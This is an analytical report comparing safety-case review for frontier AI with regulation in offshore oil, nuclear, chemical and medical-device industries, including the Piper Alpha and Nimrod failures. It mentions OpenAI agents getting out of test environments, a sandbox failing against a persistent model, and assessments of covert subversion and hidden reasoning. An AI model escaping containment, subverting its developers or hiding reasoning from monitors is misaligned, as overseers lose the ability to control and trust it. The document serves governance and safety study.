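| A model's capabilities are below a given tier | Claimed for each model, on the basis of tests and expert judgement |
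| A model below that tier poses acceptable risk | Mostly assumed |
| The safeguards are sufficient | Claimed for each model, with a written justification |
| The total risk from all four areas is acceptable | Absent |
| The company meets recognised standards | Claimed for information security |
| Outside experts agree with the conclusion | Absent; OpenAI "may solicit" their input |

To keep the justification current, OpenAI decides every six months whether to revise the model report for its most capable models. It can skip a revision if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception saves work when the old model is about to be withdrawn, but old models often stay on sale after a new one is released. An expiry date would be stricter because the justification would lapse unless OpenAI renewed it.

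### Safety cases before training

OpenAI went considerably further on 28 September, after months of incidents in which its agents got out of test environments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

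The timing addresses one of Feakins and colleagues' complaints, that AI developers argue for safety only shortly before release. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

Bu Shuqing's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, sets out what the documentation should cover. Reduced to claims, it would have to argue that:

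- the training does not reward the model for misbehaving
- the model cannot get out of the environment in which it trains
- monitoring will catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and the run will pause if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

This is mainly a control argument with several layers. If true, the second claim limits harm even from unlisted causes, while the third covers only known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's sandbox had already failed against a model more persistent than its predecessors, so a reviewer would want the second claim tested against the model in question. The guidelines call for repeated attacks on the containment, using versions of the models under training.

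*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the guidelines, lists "Residual risk completeness" among the headings for how to run the process. The phrase suggests that the people writing a case should account for all the risk that remains, which would be the nearest thing to a completeness claim in any developer's policy. But Mowshowitz worries about the "enumeration pattern", the habit of listing dangers and dealing with each, and thinks that even the full set of guidelines would not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

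The guidelines rely on organised disagreement, with no visible role for conformance to outside standards. Bu describes a "dissent report", in which somebody from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The team running the training must respond. This is very close to the search for defeaters that Barrett and colleagues recommend, except that the critic works for the company.

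The case then goes to a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Suppose that each would spot and stop a dangerous run 60% of the time. If their judgements were independent, the chance that at least one would stop it is

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

But the three veto holders read the same document and work under the same commercial pressure. If they tend to miss the same things, three vetoes may be little better than one. The dissent report helps by giving them a second document to read. Mowshowitz would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

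The guidelines also give auditors enough access to check the safety case, and require a plan for pausing all affected runs as soon as a new problem might invalidate the case. Senior leaders' performance reviews would consider safety, and the public would learn the findings of investigations into serious incidents. Publishing the safety cases would go further, because outsiders could then look for a missing hazard before an incident revealed it.

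OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it now keeps frontier training off the live internet. Later it relies more on the model's good behaviour. Clymer and colleagues expected this shift from control to trustworthiness over successive generations of models, but here it happens within the life of one model. Each review therefore needs a different argument, and evidence that supported the previous one may not carry over.

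The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, software that automatically enforces OpenAI's safety paperwork. It gives every research task its own identifier, and the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before the model responds. Any task in which the model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. Staff can stop a task within 35 seconds. In frontier research, the models also stop if Control Room fails.

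This addresses a weakness of ordinary safety cases: people can ignore them. One limit is that software can check whether someone approved a justification, but not whether the justification is good.

### Outside assessors and their four claims

Developers' commitments to independent review have become more specific. The three policies compared in an early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* expressed only an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

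On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise because the assessors get only the access each evaluation needs. OpenAI says the arrangement meets its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September, and that the assessments will complement its safety cases.

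Apollo's part of the work is the clearest example so far of outsiders assessing explicit claims about a developer's models. A team of six will spend four months on four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
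4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claims are specific enough for evidence to count against them, which is an improvement on "we use structured processes". But they are not independent, because if a model could hide its reasoning, clean test results and a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence of safety.

Suppose that staff use a model in 10,000 monitored sessions and the monitors find no attempt at subversion. If the monitors catch a fraction d of all attempts, assessors can be 95% confident that the rate of attempts is below about

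3 / (10,000 × d).

The same record gives a limit of about 1 session in 3,000 if the monitors catch 90% of attempts, but about 1 in 333 if they catch only 10%. Apollo would therefore do well to put a disproportionate share of its effort into the claim about detectable reasoning.

The four claims also do not amount to a top claim, because Apollo is assessing only one hazard, subversion. All four could be true of a model that a terrorist could use to make a weapon, or that caused a disaster by mistake. A board that received four favourable findings would still need the rest of the safety case, including an argument that subversion and the other hazards assessed are the ones that matter.

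The right to publish matters as much as access. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. Employees often know which hazards were left off the list, so this restriction could hide the most useful evidence about whether the list is complete. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has refused an attestation.

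Shared standards may come from a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027. Mowshowitz reports that its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's hope that international standards will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". A standard that defined such evidence would help a safety case more than another management standard, because it could settle individual claims about testing. Outsiders would have reason to check how demanding it is, since the companies that wrote it would also have to meet it.

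The table compares what each law, plan or policy asks of a developer.

| Law or policy | Systematic search for hazards | Conformance to standards | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, by a set process that includes four compulsory risks | The code is voluntary; companies outside it must show another adequate way to comply | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; no approval before release |
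| California, SB 53 | The developer describes how it assesses the catastrophic risks that the law defines | The developer describes how it incorporates standards | The developer describes how it uses third parties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | No audit duty like that in Illinois |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No full safety case | No full safety case | Independent audits from 2028 |
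| Australia's plan | Proposed duty to identify and manage serious risks | Proposed duty to respond to updated standards | Proposed duty to allow evaluation |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Testing, with published findings | Not among the reported duties | Routine access for independent evaluators |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Safety case review once a model reaches a named capability level | Not a condition of the review | Mainly internal councils |
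| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3 | Risk Reports connect threats, capabilities and safeguards | Not the basis of the argument | Separate pledge of embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, by processes that it does not name | Certification for information security only | Optional |
| OpenAI, guidelines for training | Layered safeguards, a dissent report and a heading on completeness | No visible part | Access for auditors; the vetoes are internal |

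## How regulators review safety cases in other high-hazard industries

Since the 1990s, companies have needed a regulator to accept their safety case before they can produce oil in British waters. No AI law in force in December 2026 requires developers to get such acceptance before releasing a model. British regulators review nuclear sites and large chemical plants in other ways, and American regulators use different methods again for reactors and infusion pumps. The regimes differ in who lists the hazards and in what happens when the reviewer is not convinced.

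### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump that another shift had taken out of service for maintenance. They did not know that a safety valve was missing from its pipework. Hydrocarbons leaked out and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil towards the fire, and large gas pipelines connected to Piper Alpha burst. Pape (1992) reports in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* that 165 workers from the platform and two rescuers died.

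Lord Cullen led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster and reported in 1990. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before, but Cullen found such inspections too superficial to test how well the company managed safety. His central recommendation, as HSE summarises it, was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should prepare a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. Chemical plants on land had been sending similar reports to HSE since the 1980s, after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 workers and a release of dioxin contaminated the Italian town of Seveso.

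Regulations to this effect followed in 1992. At first, operators had to write a new safety case every three years. HSE's *Post Implementation Review* (2020) explains that since 2005 each installation has had one safety case for its whole life, with a thorough review at least every five years. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. The EU responded with a directive based on the British system. Britain added the directive's new requirements to its own rules in 2015 and has kept them since leaving the EU.

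### The duty to identify all the major hazards

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) require a safety case to make a completeness claim. It must contain enough detail to show that the operator has identified "all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident", evaluated the risks and taken suitable measures to control them. It must also show that the operator has an adequate management system and has arranged for audits.

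The word "all" has a limited scope here because the regulations define a major accident. The definition covers fires, explosions, loss of control of a well, releases of dangerous substances, structural damage and diving accidents, plus any other work-related event that kills or seriously injures five or more people. An operator can't leave out a hazard of that size just because it fits none of the named types. California's SB 53 has no such catch-all, and covers a catastrophe only if it happens in one of the ways the statute lists.

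The duty also covers only matters that the operator can reasonably be expected to address when it submits the case. The 2006 edition of HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, written for the previous regulations, interprets the same duty similarly. Assessors look for a systematic process that identifies all "reasonably foreseeable" major accident hazards and the events that could trigger them. The operator must therefore make the completeness claim and support it with evidence about its method. An operator could meet this duty and still miss a hazard that nobody could have foreseen, which would be just as dangerous to the people on the platform.

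The owner of a mobile drilling rig must identify the major hazards of every operation the rig can perform, not just those the owner plans to carry out. The same approach would suit the hypothetical model M, whose customers will use it for things its developer never intended. But M's developer has to discover much of what M can do by testing it, whereas an engineer can work out from a rig's equipment what the rig can do.

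HSE's principles also help an assessor judge the operator's search for hazards. The operator should explain why its methods suit the installation. HSE gives HAZOP, FMEA, safety reviews and checklists as examples, but notes that none is right for everything. The search should cover combinations, such as a gas leak followed by a failure to shut off the pipe, or maintenance on a well while other work goes on nearby. It would normally include talking to the workforce.

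HSE warns against dividing risks so finely that each one looks trivial. An operator could otherwise split a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year into 1,000 scenarios, each with a 1 in a million chance, and dismiss them all. Averaging can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Suppose workers visit an unattended platform for 36 days a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying there. Per year of time on the platform, the risk is about 1 in 1,000, which the offshore industry has typically treated as the most that anyone should face. HSE considers this figure more appropriate than the 1 in 10,000 average. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it averaged the risk over all of M's conversations, most of which are about homework and recipes.

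Under the regulations, the operator must describe any relevant codes, standards and guidance it used in building and commissioning the installation, but it need not claim to conform to them. These standards and codes matter more when HSE judges whether the operator has done enough, because recognised codes make up much of the relevant good practice that its assessors treat as the minimum.

The 2015 Regulations also require every duty holder to help prepare and revise guidance on best practice, in consultation with the regulator. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up would do similar work, but no law obliges them to do it or gives a regulator a role in it.

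### From submission to decision in 180 days

The regulator gets involved long before it receives a safety case. The operator of a planned production platform first sends a design notification, early enough that it can still change the design in response to comments. The operator must also have an independent verifier examine the equipment on which safety depends, and must record any reservations the verifier has about the list of equipment. The safety case must summarise how the workforce helped prepare it.

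The operator submits the finished case at least six months before production starts. It goes to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator. Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out what happens next:

1. On day 1, the regulator assigns the people who will manage the assessment and take the decision.
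2. From day 2 to day 15, it carries out an initial review. If the case has little prospect of acceptance, the regulator sends it back. Otherwise the assessment manager writes instructions for the specialists.
3. From day 16 to day 170, specialists in different topics read the case and raise "assessment issues", to which the operator must respond formally.
4. Between days 85 and 120, the assessment manager takes stock and considers whether to postpone the decision. The operator has to agree to any extension.
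5. From day 171 to day 175, the assessment manager writes a recommendation.
6. By day 180, the decision maker accepts the case or refuses it.

For a mobile rig, or a major change to an existing installation, the whole process takes 90 days.

The specialists must keep to their instructions, and they do not have to reassess anything the regulator has already accepted. This saves a lot of time, but a mistake missed in the first assessment can go unnoticed in several later ones. The regulator has separate procedures for disagreements between specialists and for finely balanced decisions, so it at least records doubts about a case.

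Acceptance means the operator has made a persuasive case on paper. It does not transfer responsibility to the regulator or guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The operator must follow the procedures in its safety case wherever they may affect safety. Failing to do so is an offence unless the operator has a defence, such as an emergency in which following them would have put people at risk. An AI developer's system card does not bind the developer in this way.

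### What the offshore regulator can do afterwards

No production installation may operate without an accepted safety case. If the operator wants to make a material change, it must normally send the regulator a revised case three months beforehand and wait for acceptance. The regulator can also order a revision, giving its reasons and at least 28 days to comply. If it then rejects the revision, it can suspend the whole safety case, and the installation must stop operating until the regulator lifts the suspension. It can separately prohibit operation if it thinks the measures against a major accident are insufficient.

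An operator can appeal to the Secretary of State, but the decision stands in the meantime. This matters in any industry that loses money every day it waits, because operators can't use an appeal to carry on. Breaking the regulations can lead to a fine or up to two years in prison.

If the regulator concludes that an operator can no longer meet its legal duties, it must tell the licensing authority. According to HSE, this had led to the removal of one operator by 2020.

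The operator pays for the review. HSE's *Cost Recovery by the OMAR Partnership* explains that each partner charges for its time at its own hourly rates. HSE raised its rates in April (HSE, 2026), and CC Consulting's *HSE Cost Recovery Rate Increase (from April 2026)* (2026) gives the new offshore rate as £332 an hour. If six specialists each spent 75 hours on a case, the bill would be about £150,000.

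When the 2015 rules came in, 320 installations had to update their existing safety cases. HSE's best estimate is that this cost each installation about £130,000, plus an average of £8,100 charged by the regulator, or about 6% of the total. These figures suggest that most of the expense comes from preparing a safety case rather than having it reviewed, though a first case for a new platform presumably costs far more than an update.

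In the surveys for the same review, 95% of industry respondents, 93% of inspectors and 86% of workers' representatives agreed that the regime was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. All of them work within it, and most have never worked under anything else, so their agreement is better evidence of acceptance than of effectiveness. Respondents also complained that inspectors gave inconsistent feedback, especially early in the transition, and that safety cases had grown too long to be much use for telling workers about the dangers around them.

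### Nuclear sites and permission in stages

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to the licence for a nuclear site. Condition 14 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. Condition 15 requires it to review safety cases periodically, which in practice includes a major review about every ten years. Condition 23 requires a safety case that identifies the plant's safe operating limits. Other conditions allow ONR to divide construction, commissioning and modification into stages and to require its consent before the licensee starts a stage.

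In the process that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls "permissioning", the licensee writes a safety case for the next stage, and people inside the company who did not write it assess it. For the most important proposals, the licensee also takes advice from its nuclear safety committee, which must include members from outside the company. ONR's inspectors then decide what to examine, question the licensee and recommend whether to give permission.

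ONR publishes the principles its specialist inspectors use, along with technical guides on particular subjects. Inspectors currently use the 2014 edition of the principles, and ONR has issued a new edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), for consultation. Inspectors use the principles to guide their judgement and do not require a licensee to satisfy them as a checklist.

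The 2014 edition is as demanding about hazards as the offshore law. The licensee should identify all the initiating faults that could expose someone to a significant dose of radiation or let a significant amount of radioactive material escape. The search should be systematic, comprehensive and easy to audit, and it should cover human error, outside events such as floods, and every way the plant will operate. ONR (2022) is a guide to one part of this analysis. Its appendices cover techniques for identifying faults and the "fault schedule", a table that links each fault to the measures that protect against it.

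Once the licensee has found the faults, it may leave an internal fault out of the most conservative analysis if that fault is expected to occur less than once in 100,000 years, but it still has to consider whether such faults add much to the total risk. ONR's 2014 targets for accidents that kill 100 people or more are a total risk below 1 in 100,000 a year and, ideally, below 1 in 10 million. The stricter figure matches the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sample case for frontier AI, although that limit was for events with ten times as many deaths.

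Under ONR's principles on standards, equipment that matters for safety should meet appropriate nuclear codes and standards, and the more safety depends on it, the more demanding these should be. If no suitable code exists, the licensee should adapt one for similar equipment of similar importance. If there is nothing to adapt, the licensee must use experience, tests and analysis to show that the equipment will do its job. A frontier AI developer would be in this last position for most of its safeguards. ONR would not reject a case for that reason alone, but the licensee would need much more evidence than a certificate.

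### What sampling can and cannot find

A reactor's safety case can run to many thousands of pages, so ONR's inspectors read a sample. They sample most heavily where a mistake would be most dangerous or the technology is new. A serious error in the sample suggests there are others and gives the inspectors a reason to look further.

Suppose a fault schedule has 200 entries and ten contain a serious mistake. An inspector who checks 20 entries at random has a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If only one entry is wrong, the chance of picking it is 10%. An inspector with good judgement about where mistakes tend to occur can do better.

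But checking the schedule's entries, even all 200, will not reveal a fault that the licensee left out. The inspector has to start from the plant, choosing a valve or a pump, working out how it could fail, and looking for that failure in the schedule. For M, a reviewer could take a surprising result from the capability tests, or an incident at another company, and check whether the hazard log includes it. Sampling only the developer's own list tests how well the developer handled the hazards it found, but provides almost no evidence for the claim that the list is complete.

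### How ONR gives or withholds permission

ONR's handling of cracks at Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in Scotland, shows how permission in stages works. The graphite bricks in the station's reactor cores crack with age, and the safety case set a limit on the number of cracks. In 2018, an inspection of one of the two reactors found more cracks than the operator, EDF Energy, had expected, and the number later went over the limit. The reactor stayed shut while EDF wrote a new safety case. In August 2020, ONR permitted a restart for about six months of operation, after which EDF would have to inspect the core and make its case again.

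The burden was on EDF to show that the reactor was safe with more cracks, rather than on ONR to show that it was dangerous. ONR also limited its permission to the period for which the evidence was good enough, much as a dynamic safety case has an expiry date.

How long a review takes depends on the proposal. A minor modification may not need ONR's permission. A company can ask for a Generic Design Assessment of a new reactor design before anyone has chosen a site, and the assessment usually takes four or five years. The assessment of the French EPR design ran from 2007 to December 2012. The company behind the design pays for the regulators' time, and ONR recovers nearly all its costs from the nuclear industry as a whole.

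If ONR withholds permission, the licensee cannot go on to the next stage. ONR can also direct a licensee to shut down a plant or stop an operation, and it can prosecute.

### Chemical sites, where nobody "accepts" the report

The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) apply to British sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. Sites with the largest quantities, such as 25 tonnes or more of chlorine, must write a safety report. HSE and the environmental regulator for that part of Britain review the report jointly. At nuclear sites, ONR takes HSE's place.

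The operator must demonstrate that it has identified the major accident hazards and possible accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures. The duty doesn't include the word "all", but assessors still expect a systematic search. The operator can then analyse a representative set of scenarios in detail. A plant with 40 pipes carrying chlorine might model a small, a medium and a large leak instead of 40 leaks. This is reasonable if no pipe could leak worse than the large leak in the model, and the operator has to explain why none could.

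As with offshore installations, standards serve mainly as good practice. An operator can justify a storage tank by showing that it follows the recognised code for such tanks, and must explain any departure. The code would not help with a hazard from the tank's surroundings, such as a neighbouring warehouse full of explosives.

The authority examines the report and sends the operator its conclusions. People in the industry sometimes call a favourable conclusion "acceptance", which is misleading. It means that, on paper, the operator has made the demonstrations the law requires. It is not a licence to operate or a certificate that the site is safe. Inspectors then use the report to plan visits, in which they check whether the measures it describes exist and work.

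A company building a new site must wait for the authority's conclusions before it starts construction, and again before it brings in the dangerous substances. An existing site keeps operating while the authority reads its latest report. The law gives the authority a "reasonable period" for this, with no fixed number of days. The operator must review the report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident on the site or when new technical knowledge makes it necessary.

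The authority must prohibit the operation if the measures to prevent major accidents are seriously deficient, and its inspectors can also order improvements. If the evidence is inconclusive, a working chemical plant stays open unless the authority can point to a serious deficiency, whereas a new offshore oil platform cannot start until its safety case is accepted. Anthropic's draft federal bill would treat AI models roughly like working chemical plants, since the government would have to find an imminent danger before it could block a release.

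HSE's *Competent authority guidance on cost recovery* explains that COMAH operators pay for the competent authority's work according to the resources it uses. CC Consulting gives HSE's rate from April 2026 as £218 an hour. At that rate, 300 hours of assessment would cost £65,400.

### The American nuclear regulator and its review plan

In the United States, the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check an application for a reactor against a published manual called the *Standard Review Plan*. The plan for conventional reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, has a section for each part of the application. Each section lists what the staff should examine, which criteria the design should meet and what the staff must be able to conclude. Applicants can read the plan too, so they know most of the questions in advance.

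The criteria are not law. An applicant may use another method, but it must identify every difference between its design and the criteria and explain why its alternative still satisfies the regulations. Some standards, however, are compulsory. NRC regulations incorporate parts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' codes for boilers and pressure vessels, and a company that builds a conventional reactor must follow them or get permission for an alternative.

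Much of the hazard list also comes from the regulator. The review plan's chapter on accidents lists types of event for the applicant to analyse, such as a loss of coolant or a sudden rise in the reactor's power. An applicant for a new design must also do a probabilistic risk assessment, which can reveal combinations of events that are not in the plan. In Britain, the licensee must build the list from scratch and justify it.

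A published list of hazards makes reviews more consistent, which addresses a complaint offshore operators made about their inspectors. It also prevents a company from leaving out a well-known hazard. But if the regulator has overlooked a hazard, every applicant may overlook it too, and a company has less reason to search widely when it knows what the regulator will ask. The EU's Code of Practice for AI aims to combine the benefits of a fixed list and a wider search by naming four compulsory risks and telling developers to look for others.

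A regulator's standard review plan is much less useful for unfamiliar technology. In March 2020, Oklo applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build Aurora, a small reactor not cooled by water. The NRC rejected the application in January 2022 because Oklo had not provided enough information about possible accidents or which equipment was important for safety. Oklo was free to apply again. The rejection is encouraging for an AI regulator in one way, because the NRC could refuse a design its review plan was not written for without first proving that the design was unsafe.

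The NRC also took about three and a half years, from March 2017 to August 2020, to review a small water-cooled reactor by NuScale. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. Applicants pay the NRC by the hour for reviews, at a standard rate of just over $300 in 2025. Preparation costs much more than the review, as it does offshore. NuScale said it spent over $500 million developing the information for its application.

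If the NRC's staff are satisfied, they publish a safety evaluation, and an independent expert advisory committee gives its own opinion. The NRC can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it, order changes, or suspend or revoke it later. A first operating licence can last 40 years. The NRC inspects plants throughout that time, but it does not require an equivalent of the British ten-yearly review, in which the licensee must compare an old plant with modern standards.

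### Assurance cases for infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver drugs or fluids into the body at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of problems with them, including injuries and deaths. One fault was "key bounce", in which the pump registers a single key press twice, so a nurse who enters a rate of 10 millilitres an hour could give the patient 100.

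The FDA proposed in 2010 that manufacturers include an assurance case when they apply to sell a new pump, and confirmed this in guidance in 2014. It recommends this format but does not legally require it. If the top claim is that the pump is safe enough for its intended use, one branch of the case could argue that the pump does not deliver too much of a drug. That branch could include a claim about key bounce, supported by keypad tests and by a check that makes the nurse confirm any unusually high rate.

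The guidance lists categories of hazard, including software, electrical, mechanical, biological and human-use hazards, and the manufacturer has to identify the specific hazards of its own pump in each category. The categories help a company avoid overlooking a whole area, but the reviewer still depends on how thoroughly the company has searched within each one.

The FDA also publishes a list of recognised standards, including ISO 14971 on risk management. If a manufacturer declares that its pump conforms to one of these, the FDA may ask for less test data on what the standard covers. Conformance is usually voluntary, but claiming it benefits a manufacturer more directly under this regime than under the others. The declaration supports specific claims within the safety case but does not replace it.

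Manufacturers bring most new pumps to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a pump already on sale, which includes being as safe and effective. Reviewers therefore compare the new pump with an old one, which works well if the old pump has a good record but badly if both have a defect that nobody has noticed.

The FDA's staff aim to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. The manufacturer pays the same fee whether the pump is simple or complicated, about $26,000 in the 2026 financial year, with a discount for small companies. This is much cheaper than paying by the hour. The manufacturer can't sell the pump without clearance. The FDA can also act against pumps already in use, and in 2010 it ordered the healthcare company Baxter to recall about 200,000 Colleague pumps from American hospitals.

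### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who reviews | How long it takes | Who pays | Hazards | Standards | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offshore | Specialists from HSE and the offshore environmental regulator | 180 days for a production platform; 90 for a mobile rig | The operator, at £332 an hour for HSE's time | The operator must demonstrate that it has identified all major accident hazards | Describe those used; recognised codes are the normal minimum | Refuse acceptance, order revisions, suspend the case, stop operation |
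| UK nuclear | ONR's specialist inspectors, who sample the case | Four or five years for a new reactor design; otherwise varies | The licensee or the company behind the design | All faults that could cause a significant dose or release, found by a systematic search | Appropriate nuclear codes, or tests and analysis if none exist | Withhold permission for the next stage, order a shutdown |
| UK chemical sites (COMAH) | HSE or ONR, with an environmental regulator | A "reasonable period" | The operator, at £218 an hour for HSE's time | The operator must demonstrate that it has identified major accident hazards and scenarios | Recognised codes count as good practice | Delay a new site, order improvements, prohibit operation if measures are seriously deficient |
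| US nuclear | NRC staff, with an independent advisory committee | About three and a half years for NuScale; an 18-month limit ordered in 2025 | The applicant, at a little over $300 an hour in 2025 | Events in the review plan, plus a probabilistic risk assessment | Some engineering codes are compulsory; applicants justify departures from the plan | Refuse, suspend or revoke a licence, order changes |
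| US infusion pumps | FDA staff | A target of 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the manufacturer | The manufacturer, with a fixed fee of about $26,000 | The manufacturer works through the FDA's headings | Usually voluntary; a declaration can replace some test data | Refuse clearance, order a recall |

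## Where review has failed and whether it would work for AI

Review protects people only if the reviewers read the safety case and notice what is wrong with it. Three organisations worked on the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. They listed the hazard that would later destroy one of the planes, but all three let the hazard pass review.

### How Nimrod got its safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out.

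The danger had built up over 20 years. The manufacturers fitted one hot-air duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. In 2004 a duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have alerted everyone.

By then the safety case was nearly finished. The London Review of Books quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that it took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000. His executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes three phases. BAE Systems, the aircraft manufacturer, carried out the first two, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

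BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job, and it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.

The project team could have found this out from BAE Systems' reports, but did not read them carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, then signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

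The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that it had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, so most of that record was no evidence that the equipment was safe. The RAF had also been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it cited two years of running a chatbot without incident as evidence that a new agent was safe to run unsupervised for a week.

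### Which of the claims were false

H73 was on the list, so the search for hazards had partly worked, but Haddon-Cave still found that the safety case missed the key dangers. He thought a safety case prepared with proper care would have identified the fire risks from both the duct and the refuelling equipment. An entry about a hot duct is of limited use if nobody has worked out how fuel could reach it. The completeness claim therefore has to cover how each hazard could cause harm, as well as the list of hazards.

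The claim that each listed hazard was under control failed more obviously. Tim Kelly, a safety case specialist at the University of York, had warned about diagrams that contain the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer readers to the hazard log, when the real position is less straightforward. With 40% of the hazards open, a reviewer who picked five entries at random had a chance of about

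1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

of finding at least one open hazard. That check would have taken minutes and required no knowledge of aircraft.

Claims to have met the standards would also have been false. The project team had not followed its own safety management plan or properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and QinetiQ's sign-off broke the relevant regulations and standards. An honest check of conformance could therefore have exposed the problem, although Haddon-Cave complains that audits of military safety cases look at process instead of substance. An auditor who only looked for a signature would have found one, but asking which reports the signatory had read would have revealed that they had read none.

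These weaknesses were familiar. Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha inquiry had led to offshore safety cases, later chaired the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, which killed 31 people. One witness told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether a railway safety case was adequate. Another said that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". At the Nimrod's home base, none of the operators or engineers had helped to write its safety case, and very few knew it existed. At an AI company, their counterparts would be the engineers who run the training and the staff who respond to monitoring alerts.

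The Ministry of Defence was also under pressure to save money. Its logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave concluded that airworthiness suffered as a result. This supports Feakins and colleagues' argument that a safe organisation matters more as an AI system becomes more capable. They were objecting to Hilton and colleagues' 2025 work on AI safety cases, which they read as implying that arguments about organisation and training culture matter only for systems with low capability. An AI safety case should therefore include claims about the organisation, such as "the head of safety can delay a release", ideally supported by a record of a time when the head of safety did so.

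### Does arguing for safety mislead the people who do it?

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe may stop looking once they have enough favourable evidence, or interpret an ambiguous result too kindly. Asking the engineer to show that the system is dangerous gives them a reason to keep looking. Buhl and colleagues cite her among critics who think safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and to review effectively.

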